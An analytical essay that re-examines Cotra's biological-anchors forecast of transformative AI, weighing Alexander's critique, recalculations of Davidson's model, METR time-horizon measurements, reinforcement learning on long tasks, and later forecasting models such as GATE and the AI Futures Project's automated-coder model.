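Alexander's figure of 10.7 for actual annual growth combines a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute with a 3-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. He also gives 3.6 as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected, which looks like a mistake. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of 2.3 to 2.6 times a year, and a rate of 2.5 puts the medium-horizon median in 2048, close to her published date.

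The table supports Alexander's explanation of the error. Raising growth from 2.5 to 10.7 times a year brings the medium-horizon date forward by about 17 years. Switching from the medium to the short horizon at Cotra's rate brings it forward by only 9 years.

But the choice of horizon still matters. At any constant growth rate, the stretch from the short-horizon median to the medium-horizon one takes almost a third of the total time from GPT-3. If growth is 10.7 times a year, the short-horizon median falls in 2027 and the long-horizon median in 2034. That seven-year gap would be a small error in a forecast for 2050, but it matters a lot to someone making plans in 2026. Alexander's cancelling argument also works only for the median, so anyone estimating the probability of transformative AI within three years needs to know how much weight the short horizon deserves.

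Alexander's other evidence is John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Alexander says that the model, recalculated with Epoch's growth figures, gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. But besides changing the growth rates, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and he therefore lowered the training compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP.

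Crox's faster growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028 in his central case and 2030 as an average. So about half of the correction came from reducing the compute requirement, which the scaling step was supposed to estimate, by a factor of 5,000. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% had little direct evidence behind it. Alexander's claim that one mistaken rate ruined the forecast is therefore too simple, at least for the model he uses to support it.

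### Actual models beside the estimates

Cotra's short-horizon median is 100,000 times larger than a training run of 1e26 FLOP, a level that Grok-3 exceeded, and her medium-horizon median is 300 million times larger. This comparison is unfair to Cotra because her medians assume the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's framework corrects for this by counting effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by software quality.

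With algorithms improving threefold every year, one FLOP in February 2025 was equivalent to about 150 FLOP at the time of Cotra's draft. A training run of 1e26 FLOP then counted as about 1.5e28 FLOP of effective compute, which is slightly above the lifetime anchor's median and roughly 1/650 of the short-horizon median. Grok-3 used more than 1e26 FLOP, so if effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, the largest training run would reach the short-horizon median by late 2027 and the medium-horizon median by early 2031.

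By October 2026 no AI system had come near Cotra's test of raising economic growth to about 30% a year. This is mild evidence against the lifetime anchor but not against the neural network anchors, because nobody had yet trained a model with as much effective compute as those anchors require.

The conversion relies on an extrapolation much like the one in the data rule. Researchers measure algorithmic progress largely on language models, and the gains may not carry over in full to a transformative task. The measurements can also be biased. If the developers with the best algorithms also train with the most compute, researchers comparing models can attribute some of the algorithmic improvement to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. They can overestimate it if the best algorithms come from developers with little compute.

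Parameter counts can be compared more directly, though the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish them. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models with a published size, has 405 billion parameters, about 740 times fewer than Cotra's central estimate. Even a network with 2 trillion parameters would be 150 times smaller than that estimate. Llama performs roughly 8e11 FLOP per token, or about 2.4e12 per subjective second at the reading speed Cotra assumed, which is about 4,000 times less than her figure for a transformative model.

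Llama also shows how the data rule has fared. Its training compute of about 3e25 FLOP implies some 12 trillion tokens, or 30 per parameter. Cotra's worked example requires

1,700 × (4.05e11)^0.8 ≈ 3.3e12 data points

so Meta used almost four times as much data as the rule calls for. With the coefficient that matches GPT-3, the gap is about twentyfold. Because heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer, the figure doesn't prove that a network of this size needs so much text. But it does confirm that GPT-3, the obvious reference point in 2020, was a poor guide to how much data later developers would find worth using.

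Developers after 2024 also improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering, but Cotra's formula counts only the compute used in training. Alexander sees the change as a visible kink in the trend of METR's time horizons, but thinks it too small to matter over so many orders of magnitude. That seems fair for the forecast date, though longer reasoning makes training compute a less complete measure of what a model can do.

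### METR's time horizon is a different quantity

Alexander confuses two meanings of "horizon" when he rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours.

METR measures the result of training by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research. In a note on the limits of this method, METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's May 2026 chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considered measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

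Cotra's H describes an input to training, and nothing in its definition makes it equal to the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. A model trained entirely to predict the next token has an H of about a third of a second, but it may still write a program that would take a person an hour. Its success would show that short-horizon training generalises to longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor supposes. Alexander's evidence therefore, if anything, counts against his conclusion. The anchor would fail if a developer trained a brain-sized network on short data points and found that it could not do transformative work, but nobody has tried this.

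The AI Futures Project connects the two quantities more carefully and notes that its definition differs from Cotra's. It uses her concept to explain why AI systems fail at long tasks that people can complete. Developers train models mostly on short tasks because these are cheap and easy to grade. People practise tasks of many lengths while growing up, inherit the results of evolution, and need fewer examples to learn. According to this explanation, a model's METR horizon grows when developers add longer tasks to its training or when it learns more from each one.

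Even a very long METR horizon would leave much of Cotra's question unanswered. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last months involve working with other people. Time horizons also vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Cotra's example of a long task with clear feedback was making coffee in the real world, and METR's note estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for that at about two minutes.

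A 2025 essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, questions whether human working time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard. The essay's more damaging objection is that a benchmark needs tasks with precise criteria that a computer can check, and those are the tasks on which developers can most easily train a model. In the comments, a defender of METR's work replied that a trend can predict well without a theory behind it, as scaling laws do. That is a good reason to extrapolate the trend to similar tasks, but not to work whose results take a year to appear and that no program can grade, which is the work for which Cotra proposed long horizons.

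### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Since 2024, developers have trained their leading models in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, with feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing whole tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a program. The second stage is so far the closest match to the long-horizon training in Cotra's report.

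Its effect on H depends on how one counts. The AI Futures Project guesses that training might consist of 90% text prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Suppose these data points last a third of a second, ten minutes and an hour. If the percentages are shares of the number of data points, the average is

0.9 × 0.33 + 0.09 × 600 + 0.01 × 3,600 ≈ 90 seconds

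If they are shares of compute, the long tasks make up a tiny fraction of the data points and the average is 0.4 seconds. Both values are at the lower end of Cotra's forecast, far below the medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2025 that long episodes yield little information per unit of compute. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 18%, learning that token provides about 2.5 bits of information. A grade of right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the episode. An episode of 10,000 tokens, almost an hour at human reading speed, therefore provides about 25,000 times less information than predicting the same amount of text. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, each grade provides about 0.08 bits on average, and the ratio rises to about 300,000.

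This is close to Cotra's reason for multiplying by H. But a count of bits doesn't account for what the information is about. Most of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas one bit on whether a program works bears directly on the task. The low yield shows that each long data point takes a lot of compute, but not how many of them a model needs.

There the record does say something. Take a network of Llama's size and a budget of 1e26 FLOP. If the developer spent the entire budget on attempts of 10,000 tokens, the number of attempts would be at most

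1e26 / (6 × 4.05e11 × 10,000) ≈ 4e9

Under Cotra's rule, a network of that size needs 3.3e12 data points, about 800 times as many. With the coefficient that matches GPT-3, it still needs 140 times as many. If the leading models are of roughly this size and budget, they cannot have learned hour-long software tasks from as many full-length attempts as the rule requires, and must have learned most of the necessary skills from shorter data points.

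This is the best evidence against applying a long horizon to all of a model's data. It agrees with the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which a small model learned chains of maths problems only when training began with single problems. Cotra had listed this kind of transfer among the ways to shorten the horizon, and it now looks more like the normal way to train a model than an exception. The argument is incomplete, though, because the developers do not publish the sizes of the models with the longest measured horizons, and an hour of human work may correspond to far fewer than 10,000 tokens.

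A defender of long horizons can point out that reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds and a developer can generate as many problems as needed. Neither is possible for a company's strategy or a decade of research. Cotra's meta-learning argument concerned systems that learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who is generally impatient with claims that AI has hit a wall, names continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations he finds especially plausible. He would not be surprised if progress on them so far had gone only a small part of the way to human level. If those abilities require training on long episodes, Ord's argument suggests that the training will take a very large amount of compute.

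The speed of progress isn't decisive evidence either. METR suggested that horizons may have grown faster from 2024 because developers began rewarding models for completing tasks, and that such training may use compute more efficiently than pretraining as tasks get longer. It also said this could be a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. A training stage that starts with a very small share of the compute budget can grow tenfold several times without adding much to the total. Once it takes up most of the budget, growing it further takes as much additional compute as growing pretraining does.

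On balance, the evidence favours short average horizons for work that a computer can check. It has barely narrowed Cotra's wide range for the other kinds of work in her report.

### How later forecasts handled the step

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch's later model, GATE, determined the compute requirement for AGI in the same way as Cotra. Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop in which AI systems automate part of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and further automation arrives sooner. Alexander reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures account puts the new median at 2040. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034.

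The scaling step survives in this line of work in a simpler form. One spreadsheet, used to estimate how many AI systems a developer could run after training one, calculates training compute as

3 × h × 1.5 × 20 × P²

The 20 is Chinchilla's number of tokens per parameter, the 1.5 is the number of operations per parameter in one pass, and the 3 accounts for the computation needed to adjust the parameters. The horizon h is now a multiplier of only 1.5 for a run of 3e25 FLOP and 3 for a run of 1e29, whereas the ends of Cotra's range differ by a factor of a billion. Such small multipliers suit models trained mostly on text, but they assume that training does not require a long horizon, which was the possibility that troubled Cotra most.

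Epoch's Direct Approach, also from 2023, does not base its estimate on the brain. It estimates how low a language model's loss would have to be for a reader to be unable to tell its output from a person's over the length of a given task. It then uses the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss. This addresses the objection that Cotra began with a network's size instead of what the network must be able to do. Task length still matters, because a longer text gives the reader more chances to notice a difference, so the loss must be lower. Epoch treats the result as an upper limit, since a model might do a task well without imitating people so closely. The approach depends even more heavily than Cotra's on a language model scaling law holding far outside the tested range.

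The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model sets the effective compute required for AGI by extrapolating METR's measurements of coding tasks, which the forecasters consider better evidence than a comparison with the brain. The first milestone is an "automated coder", able to replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. The calculation does not use the brain, the loss, or Cotra's F, K, α and H.

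Two new uncertainties replace them. One is how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. For the group's earlier forecast, one expert's central guess was six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 working hours. Another forecaster's interval reached 1,200 years, because he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work. The first interval spans eight doublings. Horizons would take almost five years to double that many times on METR's long-run trend, or a little over two at the faster pace of 2025, when they grew about sixfold in nine months. A thousandfold change in H makes a similar difference in time.

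The other uncertainty is the shape of the trend. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, because a system that can plan, remember and learn new skills should eventually manage projects of any length. According to METR's note, the model is highly sensitive to this assumption. Changing one parameter for it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

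These forecasts have also changed considerably. The group's earlier model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone, and the new one gives 2032, mostly because the group changed how it models the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the rate in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

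The new model has no separate term for training data. It relies on the assumption that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. One of the forecasters lengthened his own timelines partly because that assumption might be wrong. He expected it to fail where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data (data generated by AI systems).
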